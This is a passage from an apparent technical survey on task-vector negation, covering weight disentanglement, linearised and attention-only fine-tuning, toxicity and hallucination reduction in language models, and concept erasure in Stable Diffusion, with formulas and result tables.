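f(x; θ_pre + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ_pre + α_tτ_t) for x in D_t

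and the output equals f(x; θ_pre) for any x outside all the sets. On a photograph of a car, only the vector for cars matters. For a single subtraction, the condition is f(x; θ_pre − λτ) = f(x; θ_pre) for every input outside the target task. What happens on the target inputs is left open, so an edit could satisfy the definition perfectly and still fail to suppress anything.

No real network meets this condition exactly, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure the distance from it. For two tasks, the disentanglement error is

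ξ(α₁, α₂) = E₁[dist(f(x; θ_pre + α₁τ₁), f(x; θ_pre + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂))] + E₂[dist(f(x; θ_pre + α₂τ₂), f(x; θ_pre + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂))]

E₁ and E₂ are averages over the inputs of task 1 and task 2. For classifiers, dist is 1 if the two predicted labels differ and 0 if they agree. If the second vector changes 3% of the predictions on task 1 and the first vector changes 5% of those on task 2, the error is 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08.

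Negation is the case α₁ = −λ and α₂ = 0. The first term is then zero, and the second is the share of predictions on the other task that the subtraction changes. This is a stricter test than control accuracy, which stays the same when a model swaps one wrong answer for another or gains as many right answers as it loses.

On ViT-B/32, the error was small near the pre-trained weights and grew once both strengths went above 1. This is consistent with the best strength usually being below 1 in practice.

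### Is CLIP simply linear near its starting point?

Earlier researchers had suspected that task arithmetic works because fine-tuning barely moves the weights, so that the small-step formula holds the whole way. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by replacing CLIP with its own first-order expansion,

f_lin(x; θ_pre + τ) = f(x; θ_pre) + ∇f(x; θ_pre)·τ

and putting the ordinary task vectors into it. If CLIP were linear over that distance, its accuracy would not have changed. Instead, accuracy on the individual tasks dropped substantially in every version they tried. With all eight vectors added, the linearised ViT-B/32 averaged 57.1%, against 71.4% for the real network. Linearity therefore cannot be the whole explanation, because the real network gets part of its accuracy from the curved part of the function.

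Negation gave the opposite result. These are the average accuracies on the eight target tasks, where lower is better, under the same 95% rule for ImageNet:

| Model | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 48.4% | 55.2% | 64.4% |
| Real network, ordinary vectors | 24.0% | 19.2% | 18.0% |
| Linearised network, ordinary vectors | 14.8% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Linearised network, vectors trained on it | 10.9% | 11.3% | 7.9% |

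The last row is what Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call fine-tuning in the tangent space, in which they linearise the network and then fine-tune the linearised version. On ViT-B/32, this left target accuracy 13.1 points lower than ordinary negation did. The extra forgetting barely affected ImageNet accuracy, which differed by less than a point between the three edits of each model.

They attribute the gain to better disentanglement, since the linearised network has a low error over a wider range of strengths. The gain may also arise because subtraction has exactly the opposite effect of addition in a linear function, so the edit can't weaken as it did in the curvature example.

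However, the user has to run the linearised network in place of the original, which takes more computation for every output. Training also takes more time and memory. In *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only*, Jin, Hou and colleagues (2024) measured this on Flan-T5-base, a language model with 222 million weights. Linearised fine-tuning took 41 minutes instead of 18 and used about twice the memory.

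They propose fine-tuning only the attention weight matrices and freezing everything else, which keeps the network closer to linear without changing how it runs. With eight vectors added to ViT-B/32, attention-only fine-tuning reached 78.4%, compared with 76.3% for tangent-space fine-tuning and 70.0% for ordinary fine-tuning.

It's less clear that attention is what matters. When Jin and colleagues also trained the feed-forward parts and the bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its output), accuracy was still 77.8%. So most of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning seems to come from freezing the rest of the network.

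Those experiments add vectors. For subtraction, *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results. On ViT-B/32, attention-only vectors lowered target accuracy to 19.4%, compared with 25.1% for ordinary vectors. On ViT-L/14 they lowered it less, to 24.9% compared with 18.1%. However, the edited ViT-L/14 kept 98.7% of its ImageNet accuracy, well above the 95% floor, so a stronger edit might have closed the gap.

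### Disentanglement comes from pre-training

Size alone does not give a network this property. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition experiment with networks that started from random weights. The separately fine-tuned ViT-B/32 models averaged 48.5% accuracy. Adding the eight vectors together gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3%. This matches the finding from linear mode connectivity that copies of a network can be mixed only if they share their early training.

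To see what pre-training contributes, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues examined the neural tangent kernel of CLIP. A kernel can be split into basic functions of the input, called eigenfunctions, and linearised fine-tuning changes the network's output by a sum of these. If the eigenfunctions that a task uses are close to zero on other inputs, its vector has little effect on those inputs. For a ViT-B/32 trained to recognise satellite images, the eigenfunctions in use were much larger on satellite images than on photographs of cars. Localised eigenfunctions like these are enough for disentanglement in a linearised network, but they aren't always necessary, since eigenfunctions that are large on other inputs can cancel out.

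### Task vectors at right angles

Comparing two task vectors is much easier than analysing a kernel. Ilharco and colleagues computed the cosine similarities between their CLIP vectors and found most pairs close to orthogonal (at right angles). The largest exceptions were between related tasks: handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, which all involve reading digits, and two sets of satellite images.

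The gradient account explains why these angles matter. If τ₂ ≈ −η∇L₂, then subtracting λτ₁ changes the loss on task 2 by about

−λ∇L₂·τ₁ ≈ (λ/η) τ₁·τ₂

The loss on task 2 stays the same if the vectors are orthogonal and rises if they point in similar directions, so making CLIP forget handwritten digits should also make it worse at house numbers. This holds only for small steps and only for the average loss, because individual outputs can still shift in ways that cancel out in the average.

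Liu and colleagues propose that both the angles and the disentanglement arise because each task relies on separate columns in every weight matrix. Fine-tuning on one task would then change only columns that have no effect on the other task's outputs. They prove that this specialisation is sufficient for disentanglement, assuming the network is linear over the distance of the edit. They also derive that columns belonging to different tasks must be orthogonal, and report that the angles between columns in a pre-trained ViT-B/16 cluster tightly around 90 degrees.

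That last observation is weak evidence, because random columns with 768 entries, the width of this network, would typically also fall within about 2 degrees of a right angle. Liu and colleagues treat it only as a clue and accept that real tasks share features. In their measurements on ViT-B/16, several pairs of ordinary task vectors were far from orthogonal.

Their remedy is OrthoReg, which adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

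sum over layers of ‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

ΔW is the change to a layer's weight matrix and I is the identity matrix. The penalty pushes the columns of ΔW towards unit length and right angles to one another, and Liu and colleagues argue that the vectors of different tasks then become more orthogonal too, which is what they observed. The effect on negation depended on the type of fine-tuning. The table gives target accuracy without and with the penalty:

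| Fine-tuning | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% → 18.6% | 20.3% → 19.5% | 18.1% → 16.3% |
| Attention only | 19.4% → 15.7% | 19.2% → 14.8% | 24.9% → 14.7% |
| Tangent space | 11.5% → 11.4% | 9.3% → 7.5% | 8.4% → 8.4% |

OrthoReg helps most where the vectors initially performed poorly. Even with it, neither ordinary nor attention-only fine-tuning performs as well as fine-tuning in the tangent space, so the angles between vectors can account for only part of the difference. The supporting proof also assumes linearity, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues had shown does not hold for ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP.

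### A proof for a one-layer transformer

In *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid assuming linearity, but only for a very small model. They analyse a transformer with one layer and a single attention head that answers yes-or-no questions about artificial data. Each input is a collection of tokens, of which some equal a pattern μ, some equal its opposite −μ, and the rest are irrelevant. The right answer is yes if μ appears more often than −μ, and no otherwise.

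Two tasks have two patterns, μ₁ and μ₂, both of length 1. Write ρ for their dot product. The tasks are irrelevant to each other if ρ = 0, aligned if ρ is positive, and contradictory if it is negative. The edited model has the weights

θ_pre + τ₁ + λτ₂

so it learns task 1 and, when λ is negative, subtracts task 2. Li and colleagues prove that the error on task 1 stays small and the error on task 2 stays large in two cases of subtraction: irrelevant tasks with λ at or below zero, and contradictory tasks with λ negative but not too far from zero. The bound on task 1's error grows in proportion to the size of λ. For aligned tasks, the theorem offers no negative λ that works.

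The proof depends on two effects of fine-tuning. Attention concentrates on tokens that match the task's pattern, and many rows of the feed-forward matrix line up with μ or −μ. If the two tasks' patterns are orthogonal, the rows from task 2 produce almost nothing on task 1's tokens. The same thing happens with the control input (0, 1) in the two-weight example, but this network has curvature.

For irrelevant tasks, the condition on λ includes zero, which means no subtraction. The proof starts from random weights, so a model that has learned only task 1 already fails at task 2. The theorem therefore guarantees that subtraction leaves task 1 intact, but doesn't show that it removes an ability the model had. It's also odd that the proof works from random weights, since Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that task arithmetic fails from such a starting point. The neatly separated patterns in the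 artificial data seem to serve the same purpose as pre-training in a real network.

Li and colleagues also tested the three cases on a pre-trained image classifier that had to say whether a coloured digit was odd or even. In the first task, most odd digits were red and most even ones green. The second task used the same link between colour and digit (aligned), the reverse link (contradictory) or no link (irrelevant). They chose the λ that gave the largest gap in accuracy between the tasks:

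| Relation | Best λ | Task to keep | Task to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | −0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Contradictory | −1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |
| Aligned | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |

Guessing would score about 50%, so in the irrelevant case the model lost the ability to do the second task. In the contradictory case it scores 5%, and it could not be wrong that often without information about the right answer. It has learned from the first task to read the colours the other way round.

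### From classifiers to generators

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers. Zhou, Ortiz-Jimenez, Liu and their colleagues worked mainly with image models that choose a label. Jin and colleagues also used Flan-T5, which produces text, but tested it on benchmark questions with short, fixed answers. The evidence for free-running text is the GPT-2 experiment, which shows that negation can work in a generator but doesn't explain why.

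The definition of disentanglement is hard to apply to language models because it needs a separate set of inputs for each task. Pictures of cars and pictures of digits are separate inputs, but a single prompt such as "What do you think of my neighbour?" can lead to either an insult or a kind word. Requiring the edit to leave next-token probabilities unchanged after any text without abuse would not work either, because the text just before the first abusive word contains no abuse, and the edit has to change the probabilities there.

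Li and colleagues did try negation on a generator, the language model Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice* together, then subtracted a vector for the first Harry Potter book alone. To measure what the model remembered, they used Rouge-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that the model's continuation shares with the book. They repeated the test with a LoRA of rank 32 as the task vector. Similarity in the table is the average cosine between the outputs of the models fine-tuned on each book:

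| Book | Similarity to the first book | Fall in score, full vector | Fall in score, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter*, first book | – | 37.2% | 35.5% |
| *Harry Potter*, second book | 0.498 | 34.7% | 24.1% |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 0.239 | 15.1% | 13.8% |

As the theory predicts, the more similar book was damaged more. But the full vector separated the texts poorly. The second book lost nearly as much as the first, and an 1813 novel by another author lost 15%. If Phi-1.5 had been disentangled for these texts, the second book and the novel would both have kept their scores. The LoRA made the model forget almost as much of the first book as the full vector did, and it did less harm to the second. This is a reason to try low-rank vectors first, though the evidence comes from one model and three books.

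## How much does subtraction reduce toxic and other unwanted text?

In the best-known test of negation on generated text, Ilharco and colleagues reduced the share of toxic outputs from GPT-2 from 4.8% to 0.8%. The reduction is large, but GPT-2 is a small, old model, and the figure depends on how one samples and scores the text. Later researchers repeated the edit with LoRA and tried it on chat models and against social bias and made-up facts, with more mixed results.

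### The GPT-2 experiment

Civil Comments is a public collection of reader comments from news sites, each with a toxicity score between 0 and 1 based on human ratings. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large for five epochs on the comments that scored above 0.8 and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original weights. They generated 1,000 texts from the edited model, starting each with "I don't care if this is controversial" to make toxic outputs more likely, and scored the texts with Detoxify, an automatic classifier.

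The control was perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log p(token | tokens before it))

A model that always divided its probability evenly among 16 tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 16. GPT-2 Large went from 16.4 to 16.9, which means that the probability it gave to the correct token fell from 6.1% to 5.9% (as a geometric mean). These are the full results:

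| Model | Toxic outputs | Average toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 0.56 | 16.6 |
| Random vector | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 0.03 | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.45 | above 10¹⁰ |
| Negation | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |

The random vector changed nothing, which rules out the mere size of the edit as the cause.

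Gradient ascent removed every toxic output by destroying the model's ability to predict text. The model's perplexity was above ten billion, far worse than the 50,257 it would get by guessing at random among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens.

Instead of using negation, one can fine-tune the model on non-toxic text. When Ilharco and colleagues did this with comments that had toxicity scores below 0.2, toxicity fell to 1.8%. Some of the benefit is therefore available without subtraction, but this fine-tuning raised perplexity more than negation did.

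### How precise are these percentages?

With 1,000 texts, 0.8% means eight toxic ones, and another batch from the same model could easily have contained five or twelve. If p is the observed share and n the number of texts, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For p = 0.008, the interval is (0.0099 ± 0.0058)/1.0038, or 0.4% to 1.6%. For the original model's 4.8%, it is 3.6% to 6.3%. The intervals are far apart, so the reduction is real. Its size is less certain. The original rate is six times the reduced rate, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about three to about thirteen.

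The advantage over non-toxic fine-tuning is less certain. The fine-tuned model produced 18 toxic texts and the negated model produced eight. If both models had the same underlying rate, 26 toxic texts would split at least this unevenly about 7.5% of the time.

Negation reduced toxic outputs less on the smaller versions of GPT-2, from 4.3% to 1.8% for GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% for GPT-2 Small. The drop for GPT-2 Small could be chance, especially since a random vector lowered its rate to 3.2%. Ilharco and colleagues conclude that the method works better on larger models. The figures fit that conclusion, but they cover only three model sizes.

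These intervals cover only the random variation in sampling texts from a given model. A new fine-tuning run produces a new vector, which changes the result. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Large, with full fine-tuning and nearly the same final perplexity, toxic outputs fell from 5.8% to 2.0%, a threefold reduction instead of a sixfold one.

### What can a toxicity score miss?

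Detoxify is a neural network trained on people's ratings of online comments, so it is best at recognising the kind of abuse found there. It can overlook contempt in polite words, such as "people like her never finish school", and it can flag a harmless sentence that quotes a slur. The measured share of toxic outputs would fall even if an edit only made GPT-2 swear less and insinuate more, or change the subject whenever religion or race came up.

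The share of texts counted as toxic also depends on the cut-off. Zhang and colleagues counted a text as toxic if it scored above 0.8, so a text at 0.79 would not have counted. The cut-off doesn't seem to explain the result for GPT-2 Large, because the average score also fell, from 0.06 to 0.01.

The gradient-ascent row shows how the classifier behaves on text unlike its training data. None of the outputs counted as toxic, yet their average score was 0.45, several times that of the original model. GPT-2 Medium and Small, which gradient ascent ruined just as thoroughly, averaged 0.00. Such scores are weak evidence of whether the text was offensive.

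Ilharco and colleagues ran a second test with a different classifier, Perspective, and a different set of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts. They generated 25 continuations for each prompt and averaged the highest toxicity scores across prompts. This test is much harder because if every text independently had a 0.8% chance of being toxic, 18% of prompts would still get at least one toxic continuation. At a 4.8% chance, 71% would. Negation lowered the average highest score with little change in perplexity, but there was still much room for improvement on a subset of 1,200 challenging prompts.

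### Subtracting a LoRA

Zhang and colleagues also tested negation with two cheaper kinds of fine-tuning. One was LoRA. The other, (IA)³, leaves the weight matrices alone and learns multipliers for some of the model's activations. A multiplier of 1 changes nothing, so the opposite of a multiplier l is 2 − l. For example, 1.2 becomes 0.8. The results on GPT-2 Large were as follows, where the unedited model had 5.8% toxic outputs and a perplexity of 16.44:

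| Fine-tuning | λ | Toxic outputs after fine-tuning | Toxic outputs after negation | Perplexity after negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.5 | 50.2% | 2.0% | 16.94 |
| LoRA | 1.0 | 34.3% | 0.1% | 16.67 |
| (IA)³ | 0.6 | 20.5% | 0.9% | 16.92 |

Negating the LoRA left one toxic text in 1,000, with a 95% interval from about 0.02% to 0.6%. This is clearly better than full fine-tuning, and perplexity rose less. Zhang and colleagues suggest that LoRA and (IA)³ disturb unrelated abilities less because they change fewer parameters. The LoRA edit used the largest λ they allowed, so a stronger edit might have been possible without raising perplexity too much.

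The most toxic fine-tuned model doesn't necessarily give the best vector to subtract. In this respect the text results differ from those on CLIP, where negation worked best for the tasks that fine-tuning improved most. Fine-tuning with LoRA produced a less toxic model than full fine-tuning did, but subtracting the LoRA vector worked better. After fine-tuning, GPT-2 Small produced toxic text 62.9% of the time, more than either larger version, but negation helped it least.

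### Chat models and larger models

GPT-2 only continues text, whereas a chat model has to follow instructions, some of which ask for abuse. For their Alpaca-LoRA experiment, Zhang and colleagues built 26,792 toxic training pairs by taking toxic comments from Civil Comments and having ChatGPT write an instruction for each comment to answer. They subtracted the vector at λ = 0.4 and tested the resulting model on 100 toxic and 100 normal instructions.

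On the toxic instructions, the share of toxic answers fell from 20% to 6%. With only 100 answers, the intervals are wide (13% to 29% before, 3% to 12% after), but they do not overlap. On the normal instructions, neither model gave a toxic answer. The reduction on the toxic instructions is much smaller than the one LoRA achieved on GPT-2, perhaps because these instructions call for toxic text.

GPT-4 graded how helpful the answers were, and three people compared them in pairs, in no fixed order. On toxic instructions, the grade rose from 6.85 to 7.13, and the judges preferred the edited model 36% of the time and the original 24%. On normal instructions, the grade fell from 7.87 to 7.63, and the judges preferred the edited model 27% of the time and the original 31%. The edit may make ordinary answers slightly worse, but this test is too small to establish that.

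*UniDetox* (2025) used negation as a baseline on four newer or larger models: GPT-2 XL, OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B. Its own method fine-tunes a model on detoxifying text produced with GPT-2 XL. On GPT-2 XL, negation kept the generated text diverse but reduced toxicity less than UniDetox did. The effect of negation also varied more from model to model, and on Falcon-7B it did worse than a simple baseline made from GPT-2 samples. A setting that works for one model may therefore not suit another, and an editor may have to test each model separately.

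The largest models in these toxicity tests, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B, have about 7 billion weights each and are pre-trained models rather than chat models. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) uses Llama chat vectors but subtracts only a component of the toxic vector, so it doesn't test plain negation. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2023) similarly subtracts an extracted "deficiency" from a LoRA trained on good examples, to reduce untruthful and toxic answers from LLaMA-7B. Alpaca-LoRA remains the clearest case of plain negation of toxicity in an instruction-following model, but it differs greatly from today's chatbots in size and training.

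### Social bias

*Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning* (2024) applies the same procedure to stereotypes, using biased text as the fine-tuning data. It describes toxicity as the easier of the two problems.

One reason may be that a stereotype usually involves no bad words. Every word is harmless in both "The engineer said that he" and "The engineer said that she", and the bias is the gap between their probabilities. Lower toxicity is always better, but the target for bias is a gap of zero, which an edit can overshoot.

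Suppose a model's log-odds of "he" against "she" are 0.8 after "engineer" and 0.3 after "lawyer", and that fine-tuning on biased text raises both by 1. Subtracting the task vector at λ = 0.8 then lowers both by about 0.8. This makes the pronouns equally likely after "engineer", but it lowers the log-odds after "lawyer" to −0.5, which makes "she" 1.6 times as likely as "he". No single λ removes both biases. Using the largest λ that leaves perplexity nearly unchanged, as Ilharco and colleagues did for toxicity, would be a poor rule here, because perplexity on ordinary text doesn't measure whether a bias has reversed.

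### Made-up facts in dialogue

In *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation*, Daheim, Dziri and colleagues (2023) tried to stop dialogue models from hallucinating, which here means generating statements that the document given to the model does not support. If the document dates a comic-book hero's first appearance to October 1956, a response that gives November is a hallucination, and so is any added claim that can't be verified from the document.

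They worked with Flan-T5 models of 250 million and 780 million weights. First they fine-tuned a model on ordinary dialogues to get the weights θ₀. Then they trained it further on hallucinated answers to get an "anti-expert" with weights θ_AE, so the task vector is τ = θ_AE − θ₀. For one dataset, they had answers that people had labelled as hallucinations. For others, they replaced the document with a random one from the dataset, so that the answer no longer matched it. This worked about as well as the labelled data.

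Plain negation multiplies every entry of τ by the same λ. Daheim and colleagues argue that some weights contribute more to hallucination than others, and they estimate how much each one matters with the Fisher information:

f = average over the data of (the derivative of log p(answer) with respect to that weight)²

If a small edit moves each weight i by δᵢ, the model's output distribution shifts by approximately ½(f₁δ₁² + f₂δ₂² + …), so a weight with a large f has a large influence. (The measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the formula ignores interactions between weights.) Let f₀ be the value for the original dialogue data and f₁ the value for the hallucinated data. For each weight, Elastic Weight Removal calculates

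w = λ₁f₁ / (λ₀f₀ + λ₁f₁)

θ′ = θ₀ − wθ_AE

Weights that matter mostly for hallucination have a large w and change a lot, while those that matter mostly for good answers change little.

The second line subtracts a share of the anti-expert's whole weight, not just of the task vector. Substituting θ_AE = θ₀ + τ gives θ′ = (1 − w)θ₀ − wτ. Fine-tuning usually changes a weight only slightly, so a plausible example is θ₀ = 0.50, τ = 0.02 and w = 0.1. The new weight is then 0.45 − 0.002 = 0.448, whereas plain negation with λ = 0.1 would give 0.498. Nearly all of the change comes from shrinking the original weight towards zero. Taken literally, the formula is therefore closer to selective weight shrinking than to negation, and a comparison with shrinking alone would show how much the task vector adds.

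To measure hallucination, Daheim and colleagues used several automatic scores. One of them, Critic, is a classifier that flags unfaithful answers. The table gives the percentage it flagged, for chats based on Wikipedia passages and for customer-service chats based on lists of frequently asked questions:

| Model and data | Unedited | Plain negation | Elastic Weight Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million weights, Wikipedia | 24.3 | 19.4 | 18.1 |
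| 780 million weights, Wikipedia | 26.7 | 16.7 | 16.9 |
| 250 million weights, customer service | 6.2 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 780 million weights, customer service | 6.9 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

By this measure, plain negation reduces hallucination in all four cases, and Elastic Weight Removal beats it in only two of them. The other scores favour Elastic Weight Removal more. In the Wikipedia chats with the smaller model, for example, plain negation reduced the word overlap between the answers and the document from 78.6 to 74.4, while Elastic Weight Removal raised it to 80.8. On a third dataset, which draws on several customer reviews at once, plain negation reduced the flagged share from 76.6% to 60.0%, and Elastic Weight Removal reduced it to 41.1%.

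Human judges gave the most reliable evidence. Three graduate students rated 218 answers from each of several systems, asking whether everything in an answer came from the document. Here the researchers subtracted the vectors from a stronger starting model, CTRL, which uses special control tokens to request faithful answers. Cooperation runs from 1 to 3 and rewards answers that respond to the user and move the conversation along. Paraphrasing runs from 1 (mostly copied) to 2 (rephrased). These are the results for the Wikipedia chats:

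| Model | Fully supported answers | Cooperation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 72.3% | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| CTRL | 85.5% | 1.58 | 1.12 |
| CTRL with plain negation | 88.8% | 1.58 | 1.16 |
| CTRL with Elastic Weight Removal | 96.8% | 1.50 | 1.08 |

Elastic Weight Removal made the answers more faithful, but also less cooperative and closer to copies of the document. This makes sense, because quoting the document is the safest way to avoid contradicting it. Plain negation improved faithfulness over CTRL by a smaller amount, without making the answers less cooperative or closer to copies. In the customer-service chats, however, both edits made the answers slightly worse in both of these respects.

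Daheim and colleagues tried to reduce the copying by adding a second vector, from a model trained on well-paraphrased answers. When they applied both vectors to Flan-T5, paraphrasing in the Wikipedia chats rose to 1.25, but only 75.1% of answers were fully supported, not much more than the original 72.3%. A perplexity check would have revealed little of this trade-off, because copied sentences are fluent.

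### What does a contrast cancel?

A model fine-tuned on toxic news comments learns to be abusive, but it also learns to sound like somebody commenting on the news. Its task vector contains both lessons, and subtracting it pushes the model away from both. A contrastive vector avoids this by taking the difference between two models that developers have fine-tuned on opposite data:

σ = θ₊ − θ₋ = (θ_pre + τ₊) − (θ_pre + τ₋) = τ₊ − τ₋

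The pre-trained weights cancel, and so does any change common to both rounds of fine-tuning. Suppose one weight controls how much the text resembles a news comment and another controls how insulting it is. Training on toxic comments might give τ₊ = (0.30, 0.20), and training on civil comments might give τ₋ = (0.30, −0.05). The contrastive vector is then (0, 0.25), and subtracting it makes the text less insulting without changing the first weight. In real networks the shared part won't cancel completely, because two training runs never change the weights in exactly the same way. The more the datasets differ in topic or length, the more the vector reflects those differences too.

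Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic and on non-toxic comments, but their table only shows separate results for the two models. Contrastive Parameter Estimation, an earlier method from 2021, combines both kinds of model. It adds λ(θ_E − θ_AE) to the original model, where θ_E comes from training on good examples. When Daheim and colleagues used it in the Wikipedia chats, Critic flagged 13.2% of answers from the smaller model, compared with 19.4% for plain negation. In the customer-service chats it made little difference to that score (2.3% against 2.5%), and the answers resembled the reference answers less. Daheim and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data left for training the good model.

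Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, studied contrastive vectors more systematically. They had GPT-4o-mini write training answers in opposite styles and fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights, on each pair. There were five pairs: concise and verbose, easy and hard vocabulary, simple and complex sentences, positive and negative sentiment, polite and rude. Then they formed

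θ₋ + λ(θ₊ − θ₋)

for values of λ from −0.5 to 1.5. Values between 0 and 1 mix the two models. Anything outside that range extrapolates, as negation does, and can produce text that is more concise or more verbose than either set of training answers. An earlier paper, *Continuous Language Model Interpolation yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (2024), explored only the region between such models.

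Ideally, equal increases in λ would change the style by equal amounts. Wang and colleagues measured the departure from a straight line as a normalised squared error. The error was 0.0015 for vocabulary and 0.0013 for sentence structure. It was about ten times larger, but still small, for sentiment (0.0149) and politeness (0.0158), the styles closest to toxicity. The average error over all their tests was lower than when they fine-tuned a new model on a mixture of two styles for each λ.

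They also added the vectors to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the developer's own chat version of the model, which had gone through much more training. The vectors still worked, but mostly with less effect. For the same change in λ, politeness moved 69% as far as in the first experiment, sentiment 35% and length 123%. Wang and colleagues give two likely reasons. The chat model starts from a neutral style, which leaves less room for change in either direction, and styles take different forms in different tasks. On mathematics problems, the length vector had 38% of its original effect.

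Someone who wants a politer chatbot could make the vector once, on the base model, and subtract it from the chat version at a higher strength. This requires a second dataset and a second round of fine-tuning. Unlike plain negation, the edit moves the model towards the style of the good examples as well as away from the bad ones.

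## Can subtraction erase a concept from an image generator?

Subtraction can make an image generator much less likely to produce a chosen concept. Pham and colleagues tested it on ten kinds of object in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. A classifier recognised the requested object in 78% of the original model's images and 11% of the edited model's. Some other methods do better on plain requests, but subtraction works better when a user reaches the concept without naming it. Its main drawback is that it also makes unrelated images worse.

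### Why edit the weights?

Concept erasure means changing an image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen object, style or person. Common targets are nudity, the styles of living artists and the faces of real people.

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) describes the weaknesses of filtering, the obvious alternative to subtraction. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit images, but users could easily disable it because the code was public. For version 2.0, the developers filtered explicit images out of the training data and retrained the model, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. On 4,703 test prompts, version 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and version 2.0 still produced 417.

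Editing the weights takes far less computation than retraining, and the edited model has no separate filter to switch off. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists methods that edit the text encoder, which turns the prompt into embedding vectors, and others that edit the cross-attention layers, through which these vectors influence the picture. Pham and colleagues edit all or large parts of the U-Net, the network that predicts noise.

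### An edit tied to the prompt

The best-known weight edit for erasing a concept is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), introduced by Gandikota and colleagues. It trains the model to steer its output away from the concept when prompted with the concept's name.

Stable Diffusion normally exaggerates the effect of a prompt. At each step, the program runs the network twice on the noisy image x, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and combines the two noise predictions:

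guided prediction = ε(x, ∅) + g[ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

The guidance scale g is greater than 1, so the guided value lies further in the direction of the prompt than the network's prediction for that prompt. If one entry of the prediction is 0.2 for the empty prompt and 0.6 for "Van Gogh", then with g = 3 the guided value is 0.2 + 3 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 1.4.

ESD aims for a model that makes an image x less probable the more clearly it shows the concept:

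P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c | x)^η

The number η sets the strength of the erasure. With η = 1, if the model assigns one image a 90% probability of being a Van Gogh and another a 1% probability, the first image becomes 90 times less probable relative to the second.

A diffusion model works with gradients of log-probabilities, so the next step is to take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to x. By Bayes' rule, log P(c | x) equals log P(x | c) − log P(x) plus a term that does not depend on x. This gives

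∇log P_new(x) = ∇log P(x) − η[∇log P(x | c) − ∇log P(x)]

The predicted noise is proportional to such a gradient, so the same combination applies to the noise predictions. The training target for the edited model is therefore

ε_new(x, c) ← ε(x, ∅) − η[ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

where both predictions on the right come from a frozen copy of the original. In the example, the target is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. If the prediction for the empty prompt stays at 0.2, guidance now gives 0.2 + 3 × (−0.4) = −1.0. The mechanism that used to amplify the style now pushes the picture away from it.

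Training takes 1,000 steps and needs no image dataset, because the model being edited generates the noisy images itself. Of the two main versions, Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for erasing named artists' styles and ESD-u for erasing nudity. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers. ESD-u changes the other layers, which contribute to a concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. When they used ESD-u to erase Van Gogh's style, other artists' styles lost some of the same features.

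Both versions compute their target from the concept's name, so training directly constrains the model's response to "Van Gogh" but not to other inputs that produce the same style. Gandikota and colleagues wrote that users could not circumvent the edit even with access to the weights. Pham and colleagues doubted this and searched for other embeddings that produce Van Gogh's style, at various distances from the embedding of his name. They found many in the original model. ESD blocked those close to the name, but the model still produced the style across most of the remaining range.

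### Fine-tuning without a caption

To negate a concept, Pham and colleagues used images of it instead of its name. They collected 30 images per concept, 15 from Google Images and 15 generated by Stable Diffusion, and fine-tuned the U-Net on them for 1,000 steps with an empty caption for every image. Then they subtracted a multiple of the resulting task vector from the original U-Net's weights.

If the training images were captioned "Van Gogh", fine-tuning could work largely by strengthening the link between that name and the style. With an empty caption, there is no name to link, so fine-tuning has to make the style more likely in general. Subtracting the resulting weight change is meant to make the style less likely in general.

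An empty caption is still one particular input, however, and the edit has to carry over from it to real prompts. To first order, subtraction suppresses the concept under a given prompt only as far as fine-tuning on the uncaptioned pictures would have strengthened it there. Guidance makes this essential. Rearranged, the guided prediction is

g ε(x, c) − (g − 1) ε(x, ∅)

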